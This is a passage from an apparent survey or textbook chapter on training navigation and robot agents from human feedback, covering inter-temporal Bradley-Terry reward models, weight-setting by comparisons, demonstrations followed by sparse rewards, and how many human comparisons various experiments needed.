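The reward model takes in everything the agent has seen and heard up to some moment and outputs one number, the *utility* U. To train it, the program picks two moments in an episode, with utilities U₁ for the earlier and U₂ for the later, and checks which marks lie between them:

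- only positive marks: loss = −ln σ(U₂ − U₁)
- only negative marks: loss = −ln σ(U₁ − U₂)
- no marks: loss = C × (U₂ − U₁)²
- marks of both kinds: the program ignores the pair

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and C sets how much the unmarked pairs count. The first two lines are the Bradley-Terry formula with two moments in place of two clips, so Abramson and colleagues call the method *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry*. (The formula in their main text lacks a minus sign and has the two moments the other way round. The version above follows the algorithm in their appendix.)

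Suppose the utility U is 0.5 while the robot is in the hallway and 2.5 once it is in the kitchen. If a rater made one positive mark in between, the model assigns an 88% chance that the later moment is better, and the loss is 0.13. If there is no mark, the loss is 4C, and training pushes the two utilities together. The utility therefore tends to stay level during uneventful stretches and change at the kinds of events that raters mark.

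The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(next moment) − U(now)

Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to

[U₁ − U₀] + [U₂ − U₁] + … + [U_T − U_{T−1}] = U_T − U₀

where the subscripts now count steps. Everything between the first and last moments cancels, as it did with potential-based rewards. Those came on top of an ordinary reward that defined the task, however, and the Playhouse agent has no other reward. The rise in utility is the whole of its goal.

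Using differences in utility as the reward also avoids two problems with learned rewards. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the rewards unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the utilities have no fixed zero. The method also avoids the trap that Marklund and his co-authors described, because a robot that stands in the kitchen earns about 0 per step once its utility stops rising.

The sum is exact only without discounting, and Abramson and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.96. The agent still can't gain by undoing its own progress. If picking up the mug raises the utility by 1 and dropping it lowers the utility by 1, doing both repeatedly earns 1 − 0.96 + 0.96² − …, or about 0.51, while picking it up once and holding on earns 1. But this discount halves a reward's weight every 17 steps and leaves less than 2% of it at 100 steps, so the agent depends on raters having marked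 the intermediate stages.

The program also made some examples of bad behaviour without human work. In a third of the episodes, it replaced either the instruction or the agent's own words with those from another episode, and treated the result as bad behaviour. Abramson and colleagues tried a second kind of reward model, which predicted whether a rater would click at each step and used the predicted marks directly as rewards. It improved on imitation, but by much less than the utility model.

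Millions of steps of training would take too much of a live setter's time, so the program rebuilt the house from an old session and replayed the recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. However, a recorded setter can't answer a question or react to what the agent does. Throughout this stage, the agent also kept training to imitate people.

### What the marks achieved

In live sessions, setters judged the agent successful on 89% of their requests. The paper reports this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse and took longer. On an automatic test of placing one named object next to another, the agent trained on the marks succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, which had stopped improving with further imitation. An imitation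 agent with more than twice as many parameters also did worse than the one trained on the marks.

Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on written rewards, using programmed success checks for six tasks, such as lifting a named object or counting things. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly in 162 scenarios taken from sessions in which people had set out to challenge the agent. This is good evidence that people's judgements can convey goals that a practical written reward misses. However, these agents also practised on a much narrower range of instructions, which may explain some of their poor performance.

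The team ran the cycle twice for one kind of request, building a tower. They collected and marked 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a better agent, then collected another 66,000 with that agent. The agent from the second round scored higher than people on this task.

The study provides less evidence about whether feedback can get an agent to a goal it has never reached. Every agent trained on the marks had first learned from recordings of people, so it could already cross a room and pick things up. Raters also tend to judge what they can see in the moment. If the only way to a mug leads through a room that raters usually mark as a detour, the agent may avoid that room, a danger that Abramson and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't measure how the results depend on the amount of feedback, so the study doesn't show whether five million marks were necessary or a tenth of them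 would have been enough.

### Letting people set the weights

The Playhouse team learned the whole reward from people. In *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023), programmers write the components of the reward and people decide only how much each one counts. The paper's first example is similar to the considerate mug search, with a robot that has to find something at midnight without waking a child who has just fallen asleep. Another user may be in a hurry and not mind a few bumps.

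The programmers wrote five objectives for object search:

- finishing quickly
- taking a short path
- covering more of the house
- seeing more objects
- safety, meaning few collisions and no spots where the robot could get stuck

The reward at each step is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅r₅, where each r is the score on one objective and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. Designers normally fix the weights before training, but Hwang and colleagues drew new ones at random for every episode and gave them to the policy as an input alongside the camera image. They trained a single policy this way for 130 million steps in 10,000 computer-generated houses. Because it was trained with a wide range of weights, a user can change the robot's behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining the policy.

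One way to find those weights is to have a person watch two recordings and pick the better one. The program then looks for the weights that best explain the person's answers under the Bradley-Terry formula. It estimates only five weights, while an ordinary reward model has thousands or millions of parameters. In a second version, the person compares two groups of recordings. The policy uses the same weights for every recording in a group, and each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights.

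Hwang and colleagues measured success by the *cosine similarity* between the estimated weights and those that experts had chosen for the same scenario. The similarity is 1 when both sets of weights have the same proportions. The number of recordings in the table follows from the group sizes.

| Comparison | Answers | Recordings watched | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording against one | 20 | 40 | 0.356 |
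| | 50 | 100 | 0.358 |
| | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 |
| Two against two | 5 | 20 | 0.689 |
| | 10 | 40 | 0.793 |
| | 25 | 100 | 0.935 |
| Five against five | 2 | 20 | 0.722 |
| | 4 | 40 | 0.682 |
| | 10 | 100 | 0.862 |

Setting all five non-negative weights equal gives a similarity of at least 0.447 to any target, so the low figures mean that 50 ordinary comparisons left the robot with a worse estimate of what the person wanted than if it had asked nothing. Comparing one pair of recordings with another reached 0.935 for the same 100 recordings. This is probably because a single search depends a lot on luck, such as whether the object happened to be nearby, and a habit shows more clearly over two. However, the program also used the answers differently in the two versions, so grouping may not explain all of the improvement.

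Well-matched weights made only a modest visible difference. Hwang and colleagues described a scenario and showed people two recordings, one made with the weights estimated for that scenario and one with the weights for another. People picked the right recording 65.0% of the time when the weights were estimated from 25 comparisons of pairs, and 55.2% when they were estimated from 50 ordinary comparisons. Guessing would give 50%. Weights that ChatGPT chose from a written instruction reached 60.0% without any comparisons.

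Prioritizing safety may also make the robot less likely to find its object. It succeeded in 60% of test episodes with equal weights, 50% with four times as much weight on safety as on anything else, and 68% with the emphasis on covering the house. Each figure comes from only 100 episodes, so part of these differences could be due to chance. People could not weigh success against safety, because the study assumed everyone wants success and left it out of the preferences.

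People can only set priorities among objectives that somebody has already written. The midnight robot can learn to weigh collisions heavily, but none of the five weighted objectives covers staying out of the child's bedroom. The comparisons also don't teach the robot to search, because its policy learned that beforehand from written rewards.

### Asking for help during the search

A person in the house could help more directly by answering the robot's questions. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave an agent an extra action, *ask*. The reply showed which part of the camera image contained the target object, or that the object wasn't in view. The agent still trained on a written reward of 10 for success and −0.01 per step, because the reply gave it information rather than a judgement.

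To study what happens when help isn't always available, they trained four agents in ten simulated kitchens. Help was available in 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of an agent's training episodes, and at each step they told the agent whether it could ask. The table gives success rates for familiar objects in five new kitchens.

| Training episodes with help | Success with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
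| None | – | 18.6% |
| 25% | 35.7% | 23.1% |
| 75% | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| All | 71.4% | 1.3% |

The agent that could always ask for help during training did best with help and almost never succeeded without it. Removing help from a quarter of the training episodes restored the ability to search alone but lowered success by 21 points when help was available. When both the kitchen and the object were new, the agents trained with occasional help succeeded in less than 9% of episodes even when they could ask, compared with 11.9% for the agent trained without help.

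A real person would find these agents tiring to answer. In the new kitchens, the agent that always had help spent 42% of its actions asking, and the other two spent between 17% and 19%. The simulator answered in place of a person, and its answers were perfect. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the outlines it gave, success in new kitchens fell from 71.4% to 59.0%. An agent that got only yes-or-no answers reached 23.7%.

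The agent also got help only with the easier half of the problem, which was recognizing whether the object in front of it was the target. It got no help choosing which room to try, and every search took place in a single kitchen.

### Demonstrations followed by a sparse reward

The strongest results in object search with human help have come from human demonstrations rather than preferences. In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) connected a house simulator to a marketplace for small online jobs and paid people to steer a virtual robot to a named object. They collected about 80,000 searches, 70,000 of them in the Matterport3D buildings. According to the later *PIRLNav* study, this took 2,894 hours and $50,000, which works out at about 130 seconds and 63 cents per search.

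The agent learned to imitate the recorded actions, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Training gave more weight to steps where the person switched actions, because otherwise the long runs of moving forward would dominate.

After training on the 70,000 Matterport3D searches, the agent succeeded in 35.4% of episodes in new buildings, compared with 93.7% for people. The best agent trained on a written reward, which Ye and colleagues built with an exploration bonus, reached 34.6% after 240,000 attempts of its own. Ramrakhya and colleagues concluded that one human search is worth about four by the agent, although 240,000 divided by 70,000 is closer to three and a half. On the Habitat Challenge's own test, the agent trained on human searches led by slightly more, 27.8% to 24.5%.

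Imitating people's searches worked much better than imitating shortest routes. The researchers also had a program generate 114,000 shortest routes to the target, and an agent that imitated those succeeded in only 4.4% of episodes. An agent trained on a similar number of steps from people succeeded in 31.6%. The program had a floor plan, so its routes turn straight into the right room even though nothing in the camera's view indicates which room that is. People took 243 steps on average, compared with 67 for the shortest routes, and the extra steps include the looking around that the agent needs to learn.

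The agent also picked up people's searching habits. It peeked into rooms about twice as often as the agent trained on a written reward, and it sometimes turned on the spot to see the whole room, which the other agent never did. Nobody had written a reward for either habit. To that extent, demonstrations can also convey how people want something done. But the people in this study steered through empty buildings, where bumping into things had no consequences and there was no one to disturb, so the recordings contain little about being considerate.

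Ramrakhya and colleagues tried a longer task, similar to the mug robot's, in which the agent had to find an object such as a mug, pick it up, find a named surface and put the object there. An agent trained on 9,500 demonstrations succeeded about 17.5% of the time when the objects were in new places and 8.3% in new buildings. An agent trained on a written reward for exploring and getting closer never succeeded when the objects were in new places.

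In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya and colleagues collected 77,000 new searches in the HM3D buildings and trained an agent to imitate them. They then added a second stage, reinforcement learning with a reward only for success. An agent trained from scratch with this reward learned almost nothing. The imitating agent already succeeded often enough to learn from the reward, and the second stage raised its success rate in new buildings from 64.1% to 70.4%.

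Practice after imitation requires a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the return from each situation so that the training program can strengthen actions that turn out better than predicted. Imitation does not produce a critic, and one trained on the demonstrations would predict returns that are far too high because it would see only successes. If practice begins with an untrained critic, its bad predictions damage the policy. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore held the policy fixed for 8 million steps while the critic learned from the policy's attempts, then let the policy change gradually. With 20,000 demonstrations, this method raised success from 52.0% to 61.9%, while updating the policy immediately raised it only to 53.6%.

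Practice can replace some of the demonstrations. With 35,000 demonstrations, the final success rate was 66.4%, only four points lower than with 77,000. The kind of demonstration still mattered after practice. Three agents were equally successful in the training buildings before they practiced. Afterwards, the one that had imitated people succeeded in 66.1% of episodes in new buildings, compared with 51.3% for the one that had imitated a program that explores systematically and 43.6% for the one that had imitated shortest routes.

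The team also reviewed 592 failures of their best agent by hand. Only about 6% came from looping or poor exploration. Faults in the benchmark caused 36%, for instance when the agent stopped at a correct object that nobody had labelled. Another 21% involved an object on a different floor, and in 20% the object was in view but the agent didn't go to it. So an agent that has learned from people's searches seldom fails because it explores poorly, which is the problem that made the sparse reward useless at the start.

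Training an agent to explore first can also get past that problem, without human recordings. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) trained an agent only to explore HM3D houses for 110 million steps, then on sparse tasks, such as collecting apples, for 8 million more. When apples were scarce, this agent kept finding them, while an agent trained on the task reward for all 118 million steps searched only one room.

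### Object search in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems rely on vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, so they already associate mugs with kitchens. Some use such a model without any training on the task. Others are still trained on recordings of people searching, and one of the most successful reuses those from *Habitat-Web*.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentNav*, replayed 23,767 of those searches. Their robot builds a map as it moves and marks the *frontiers*, the borders between what it has seen and what it hasn't. A vision-language model chooses which frontier to visit next, and ordinary route-planning software drives the robot there. The recordings contain only single steps and turns, so the program has to infer which frontier the person was heading for. It looks ahead in the recording until one of the current frontiers disappears, which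 suggests that the person went there, and uses that frontier as the right answer.

The table gives success rates in new buildings. HM3D has two versions, and the second has better labels.

| | Human searches used | Matterport3D | HM3D, version 1 | HM3D, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Habitat-Web* | 70,000 | 35.4% | – | – |
| *PIRLNav* | 77,000 | – | 70.4% | – |
| *IntentNav* | 23,767 | 53.8% | 70.5% | 82.2% |
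| *SkillNav* | none | 48.3% | 69.7% | 75.9% |

Cai and colleagues trained only on Matterport3D, so their HM3D results come from a collection the agent had never seen, while *PIRLNav* trained on other HM3D buildings. A large part of the improvement comes from the map rather than the human searches. When Cai and colleagues had the robot pick frontiers at random, it succeeded in 58.7% of episodes on version 2, compared with 35.4% for a model that chose single movements from camera images. Learning from people raised the frontier-based robot's success rate to 82.2%.

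Small differences in such tables mean little. Version 1 of HM3D has 2,000 test episodes and version 2 has 1,000, so chance can move a score by a point or two. *SkillNav* left out some faulty episodes of version 1. *Memory Over Maps*, which involves no training for the task, reports 54.5% on Matterport3D, slightly above *IntentNav*, but it defines success by the distance to a set of approved viewpoints. Scores for the same method can also differ between papers. *VTM-Nav* (2026) lists *Habitat-Web* at 31.6% on Matterport3D, which matches the score originally reported for training on half the demonstrations, while Cai and colleagues got 14.6% when they reproduced the method. *GLAM* recommends also reporting how often a robot collides and how often it stops at the wrong thing, which would be more informative for the mug robot's owner than the success rate.

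Recent systems that use reinforcement learning often still rely on a written reward. *HiRO-Nav* (2026) gives the robot 10 for success, −0.01 per step, and the number of metres by which its straight-line distance to the target has fallen. When the robot moves away, this last part is 0 rather than negative, so that exploring isn't punished. Taken literally, this reward repeats the mistake made with the simulated cyclist of 1998. A robot that stepped 0.2 metres forward and then back could earn 0.18 each time it did this, or 45 over 500 steps, far more than the 10 it gets for finding the object. A robot that can already search when this training starts might never discover the trick.

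Searches of research preprints in October 2026 found no study that trains an object-search agent from human comparisons alone, although one may exist elsewhere. The closest work uses comparisons to improve how a robot moves after it has learned where to go by another method. In *CHOP* (2026), people compare alternative paths for the same situation, including the one the robot took, and their answers improve how it avoids obstacles.

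*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a written navigation reward and adds a learned one:

total reward = written reward + 0.2 × reward learned from comparisons

The people who compared paths preferred short, smooth ones that kept clear of obstacles. The robot trained on the combined reward took shorter paths than one trained on the written reward alone, and reached its goal without a collision more often. The mug robot could be trained the same way, with the success check rewarding it for finding the mug and the comparisons teaching it to move considerately. The learned part of the reward would have to stay small, or the robot might get more reward for moving nicely than for finding the mug.

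Other navigation studies use preference pairs without asking anyone for a preference. *Learning to Reason and Navigate* (2025) has a language model write the next instruction for a robot, and counts the instruction as preferred if it leads to the correct action. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) has a monitoring program detect when a robot has strayed from its instructions. The method then goes back to the last point where the robot was on course and pairs the robot's decision there with a corrected one. Both methods require a known right answer, so they can teach a robot to follow a route but can't teach it what its owner would like.

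## How many comparisons the experiments needed

Somebody has to answer questions to teach the mug robot what its owner would like, and the number of answers needed largely determines whether the method is practical. Published experiments range from 50 comparisons for a simulated backflip to the five million marks in the Playhouse. Information theory gives a minimum number of answers that any method needs.

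### What one answer can carry

The answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit of information, because at best it rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a program has 1,024 candidate rewards and the person answering has one of them in mind. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, finding it takes at least 10 correct answers, and 10 are enough only if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly.

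People make mistakes, which lowers the limit. If each answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits

Each answer provides 0.53 bits of information if answers are right 90% of the time and 0.28 bits if they are right 80% of the time. At 80%, the owner needs about 36 answers to identify one reward among 1,024. At 50%, the answers provide no information.

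This arithmetic roughly fits the five weights in *Promptable Behaviors*. If each weight can take ten values, there are at most 100,000 combinations, or about 17 bits, and Hwang and colleagues got a good match from 25 pairwise comparisons. The arithmetic is much less useful for an ordinary reward model. Many settings of the model's parameters produce nearly the same reward, so we can't work out how many bits the owner has to supply by counting them.

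Most comparisons also provide far less than one bit. An answer that the program can already predict with 95% confidence provides only about 0.29 bits on average. Comparisons provide much less when most searches fail. In the earlier example, where 1 clip in 2,000 shows the robot finding a mug, only about 1 comparison in 1,000 has a winner and the rest are ties. Each answer then provides about 0.012 bits on average, so 700 answers provide about 9 bits in total.

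### What the theoretical bounds depend on

Theorists have also worked out how many comparisons are guaranteed to be enough. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) analysed a method in which the agent first records pairs of episodes without any reward, looking for pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs didn't. People then compare the episodes in each pair. The program fits a reward to their answers and computes the best policy for that reward.

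The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features:

r = θ₁·φ₁ + θ₂·φ₂ + … + θ_d·φ_d

For the mug robot, the features φ might include its speed and whether it has just hit something. The program has to learn the weights θ, which may differ from one step of the episode to the next. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy comes within ε of the best possible return if the number of comparisons N is on the order of

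N ≈ κ² · B² · R⁴ · H⁵ · d² · log(1/δ) / ε²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and B and R are upper bounds on the size of the weights and features. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithms. Doubling the number of features or halving the permitted error quadruples N, and doubling the episode length multiplies N by 32.

The remaining factor, κ, depends on the largest total reward an episode can have, r_max:

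κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max)

(The paper prints 2·r_max in the exponents, which doesn't follow from its definition of κ.) κ is about 5 when r_max is 1 and about 22,000 when r_max is 10. When one episode is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, so the answers contain almost no information about how much better it is.

The formula doesn't include the number of possible policies or anything about how the environment responds to actions. In this analysis, the agent learns how to get around through practice, which takes none of people's time. However, Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent can first learn an accurate model of its environment, which is most of the difficulty for a robot in an unfamiliar house.

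The analysis also covers comparisons between single actions instead of whole episodes. The number of answers needed then depends on how much one action can change the reward under the best policy, which can be far less than the total reward of an episode. If the mug robot loses 1 for every step, the totals for two searches can differ by hundreds, but one step in the wrong direction lowers the total by only 2. This is another reason to ask people to compare actions rather than whole episodes.

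*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies feedback that arrives as one score for a whole episode. It also presents a similar method for comparisons between episodes, with the same guarantee on how much data it needs, although comparisons are a weaker form of feedback. This method needs an extra term to keep the program from overestimating the best achievable return, because comparisons give only differences between returns, not their absolute values.

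These bounds don't predict how many comparisons a deep network will need. With five features and 500 steps, H⁵·d² alone is about 780 trillion, while 25 answers were enough for the five weights in *Promptable Behaviors*. The gap is partly because the bounds allow different weights at every step and partly because they cover the worst case that the assumptions permit. A deep reward model also learns its own features, so nobody knows what value to use for d. The formula is more useful as a warning that long episodes and complicated preferences can require many comparisons.

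### PEBBLE and its budgets

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes to the 2017 training loop to learn more from each human answer.

The agent begins by exploring without any reward from people or programmers. For about 10,000 steps, it earns

r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

where the neighbours are the states it has already recorded. A state far from its neighbours is unlike anything the agent has done, so the agent learns to vary its behaviour. When people start comparing clips, they see a range of movements instead of random twitching.

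PEBBLE also reuses old recordings, recalculating all their rewards whenever the reward model changes. If early comparisons led the model to score doorways too highly, for example, a later correction also applies to every doorway the robot has already passed through. The 2017 method discarded its recordings after each update of the policy, because their scores went out of date as the reward model changed. In a test with a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved PEBBLE's performance greatly, and the exploration phase improved it further.

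The table shows how many comparisons Lee and colleagues used. In the upper three rows, they trained separate agents with each of the numbers.

| Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Walking or running, three simulated robots | 400, 700 or 1,400 | Simulated teacher |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 | Simulated teacher |
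| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | 25,000 or 50,000 | Simulated teacher |
| Swinging a pole on a cart, doing a backflip | 50 each | The researchers |
| Waving a front leg, walking on both legs | 200 each | The researchers |

With 1,400 comparisons, agents trained with PEBBLE walked and ran as well as an agent trained on the written reward. An updated version of the 2017 method used up to 2,100 comparisons but still did worse than its own counterpart trained on the written reward. In all six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE agents also performed as well as agents trained on the written reward.

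The backflip took 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye, but the difference is too large to dismiss. They also used 200 comparisons to correct a two-legged robot that had learned to walk on one leg, a gait that earned the full written reward.

Opening a drawer took far more answers than closing one, probably because the arm has to hook the handle and pull to open it, while a push almost anywhere will close it. The simulated teacher answered 128 questions every 4,800 steps, so 25,000 answers took about 940,000 steps of training. Each question showed two 10-step clips, for a total of 500,000 steps, more than half of the arm's experience by then. The well-known 2017 figure of feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience doesn't apply to tasks like this one.

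Lee and colleagues plot success against training time and don't list a success rate for each number of comparisons. In later experiments by Liang and colleagues, PEBBLE by itself had a higher success rate closing a door with 500 comparisons than unlocking one with 2,500. The number of comparisons needed can therefore differ widely between arm movements that look similar.

PEBBLE's simulated teacher never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test what happens with less ideal teachers. They used two walking tasks, with up to 2,000 comparisons, and two robot-arm tasks, with 10,000 or 20,000. Besides the perfect teacher, they programmed five others:

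- one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time
- one that chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that close pairs are nearly coin tosses
- one that pays more attention to the end of a clip
- one that calls a tie when the clips are about equally good
- one that skips the question when both clips are bad

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method often did poorly with the two teachers that could give wrong answers. By the arithmetic above, having 10% of answers wrong should only about double the number of comparisons needed, provided the program makes ideal use of the answers. Ordinary fitting evidently doesn't make ideal use of them. Fitting that assumes some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues' did, barely helped in a test on a walking robot.

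Teachers that called ties or skipped questions were more useful than the perfect teacher in the harder walking task. The same robot also walked better when the questions covered pairs for which the reward models' predictions differed or were uncertain, even though these questions produced more ties than random ones. Spreading the questions evenly over training worked about as well as asking more of them early or late.

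### From answers to hours

At 10 seconds each, 100 comparisons take 17 minutes and 25,000 take about 69 hours. People were faster in most experiments. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the crowd that guided the simulated kitchen robot took about four. In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), 1,000 comparisons of a robot in a maze took one to two hours, or 3.6 to 7.2 seconds each. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), comparisons of driving took an average of 7.09 seconds.

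| Comparisons | Example | At 4 seconds | At 7 seconds | At 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Medium-sized maze | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1,400 | Walking | 1.6 hours | 2.7 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 10,000 | Opening a door, largest budget | 11 hours | 19 hours | 28 hours |
| 25,000 | Opening a drawer, smaller budget | 28 hours | 49 hours | 69 hours |
| 50,000 | Opening a drawer, larger budget | 56 hours | 97 hours | 139 hours |

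Reported times aren't always reliable. Kim and colleagues report 500 answers in at most 10 minutes for some walking and robot-arm tasks. That is an average of at most 1.2 seconds per answer, which is hard to believe when each clip lasts three seconds.

A week of work is a lot for one drawer task, but several people can share it, and at the 2017 rate of $36 for 5,000 answers it would cost $180. Research needs many more answers because every training run produces its own clips. Ten runs of the drawer task with 25,000 comparisons each would take 278 hours even at 4 seconds an answer. The amount of labeling is the main reason researchers use simulated teachers.

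Each comparison would probably take longer for object search than for any of these tasks. When people steered the simulated robot in *Habitat-Web*, a search took about 130 seconds. If the owner watched two full searches of that length for each comparison, one after the other, 100 comparisons would take more than seven hours. Short clips would save most of this time, but many would show only a hallway.

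### People's answers in mazes

AntMaze is the small-scale test most similar to house search. In it, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The task reward is sparse because the robot earns it only within a fixed distance of the goal. Kim and colleagues trained agents for this test on real people's answers.

The agents in this study learned only from a fixed set of recordings, without exploring, an approach known as *offline reinforcement learning*. The researchers themselves compared pairs of three-second clips from the recordings, 100 pairs for a medium-sized maze and 1,000 for a large one. Their instructions were to favour a robot that headed for the goal without wandering or falling. They were to mark a clip down if its robot was walking away from the goal, even if that robot was nearer to the goal than the one in the other clip.

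An ordinary reward model scores each step by itself, so it has trouble with judgements like these. Kim and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, but the total for a clip becomes

w₁·r̂₁ + w₂·r̂₂ + … + w_H·r̂_H

where H is now the number of steps in the clip. Each reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weights w, which add up to 1, depend on the whole clip. A single moment, such as a fall, can therefore decide the comparison. The agent itself trains on the rewards without the weights.

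The table gives average scores over eight runs, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. In the recordings, robots walk either to goals that researchers picked by hand or between random places.

| Maze and recordings | Sparse task reward | Ordinary reward model, people's answers | Transformer, people's answers | Transformer, simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, hand-picked goals | 73.9 | 31.1 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
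| Medium, random goals | 68.1 | 19.4 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Large, hand-picked goals | 48.8 | 24.3 | 42.4 | 23.1 |
| Large, random goals | 44.4 | 5.9 | 19.6 | 44.5 |

In the medium maze, training on 100 answers, which took at most 10 minutes to give, worked almost as well as training on the task reward. In the large maze, 1,000 answers gave noticeably worse results, especially with the random recordings. On average, the transformer scored 49, compared with 59 for the sparse reward and 20 for the ordinary reward model trained on the same answers. The choice of reward model can therefore matter as much as the number of comparisons.

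The sparse reward did best on average, despite working badly for an untrained agent, because the recordings came from a policy already trained to reach goals. They contained many successes, so the agent could learn from the sparse reward without having to find the goal first. The experiment shows that an agent can learn where to go in a maze from 100 to 1,000 human answers, but it doesn't test whether those answers can help an agent reach a goal for the first time.

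The people answering also knew where the goal was, unlike someone watching a robot look for a mug. They were robotics researchers, so their answers were probably more careful than those of ordinary users. Kim and colleagues chose expert annotators because they expected crowdsourced answers to be noisy.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) makes it easier to test that expectation. It provides an annotation program for several kinds of feedback, large sets of crowdsourced answers, and standard versions of methods that learn from fixed recordings. Researchers can compare methods on the same human answers instead of writing a new simulated teacher each time. But because the recordings are fixed, it leaves out exploration, as the maze study does.

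### When a program gives the answers

Most of these budgets come from experiments with simulated teachers, which usually answer from a dense written reward. This is a serious weakness for object search, because a sparse-reward task lacks such a reward. In the drawer task, a dense reward typically rises as the gripper approaches the handle, so the teacher can prefer one clip even if the drawer stays shut in both, whereas a person who could check only for success would call a tie.

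In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues deliberately chose dense rewards because sparse ones add the separate problem of exploration, and they left sparse rewards to future work. They also gave the agent direct readings of its own body instead of camera images. The 20,000 comparisons allowed for an arm task were therefore used to convey a dense reward that somebody had already written.

The agent never sees this reward, only the answers to the comparisons, so the experiment does measure how well comparisons convey a goal, and researchers can use the hidden reward to score the result. This is a reasonable justification when human feedback has to tell the agent what to achieve. It is weaker when feedback has to help the agent achieve it, because whoever wrote the hidden reward has already solved part of that problem.

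People can often see progress without a formula for it, as the contractors did in *Enduro*. Anyone can see that a gripper is near a handle, for example. For tasks like these, a simulated teacher with a dense reward may be a reasonable stand-in for a person. In object search, however, a teacher that knows the distance to the mug has a floor plan that the owner watching through the robot's camera lacks. Experiments with such a teacher would probably underestimate how many comparisons a person would need to make.

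A few experiments have used teachers that judge clips by a sparse reward, and the results depend on what the clips show. The agent learned nothing from such a teacher in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where many pairs were ties. Kim and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to lift a cube or put a can in a bin, with a sparse reward for success. By their definition, the simulated teacher answered from this reward. With 100 or 500 comparisons, the transformer averaged a 77.6% success rate, close to the 78.6% of an agent trained on the reward itself. But the clips came from recordings of people steering the arm, so many presumably showed it succeeding.

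The maze results are harder to classify. The paper's general definition implies a teacher that compares behavior using only the sparse reward, but one of its examples describes the teacher preferring a robot because it is closer to the goal. Away from the goal, the sparse reward is the same at every distance. If the teacher used distance, the last column of the maze table is another result with a dense reward.

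Simulated answers can also differ from people's in ways that affect the score. In one pair of maze clips, the simulated teacher preferred a robot that had flipped onto its back because it was nearer the goal, while the person preferred the robot still on its feet. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement in all their tasks.

Human answers gave better results in some tests and simulated answers in others. With the transformer, the two led to nearly the same average score in the mazes, but human answers scored about 19 points higher on one set of recordings and simulated answers 25 points higher on another. All eight runs for each maze used the same set of human answers, so part of these gaps may come from which questions happened to be in it. In the walking and hopping tasks, the transformer averaged slightly higher with human answers, 83.7 against 80.1, while the ordinary reward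 model averaged 62.4 with human answers and 79.6 with simulated ones. On one set of hopping recordings, the ordinary model scored 11.6 with human answers and 62.8 with simulated ones.

An ordinary reward model probably did well with a simulated teacher because the teacher's answers follow the same simple sum of rewards that the model assumes. A method can therefore look efficient in simulation and fail with real users. However, the scores come from the written reward, so a person who sensibly marks down an ugly hop can make the agent score worse.

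### Comparisons and labels by the clock

A comparison takes longer than a simple label, so the method that needs fewer answers may still take more human time. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the two methods by minutes of human time in a car-racing game. The car earned 10 points for each new piece of track and lost 1 for each step on the grass or kerb, but the researchers used these points only to evaluate its driving.

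The program first learned a simulator of the game from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose, and judged short clips from these drives. In one version, the person labelled individual moments as good, neutral or unsafe. In the others, the person compared pairs of clips. To drive in the real game, the program tried many sequences of actions in the simulator and followed the one with the highest predicted reward.

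| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| Comparisons | 7.09 | 500 | 59 minutes |
| Comparisons, ties allowed | 7.36 | 500 | 62 minutes |
| Comparisons with a safety judgement | 7.88 | 500 | 66 minutes |

With more than about 20 minutes of feedback, the cars trained on comparisons scored considerably higher than the one trained on labels that took the same amount of human time. In some episodes, the car trained on comparisons with ties nearly matched one trained directly on the points.

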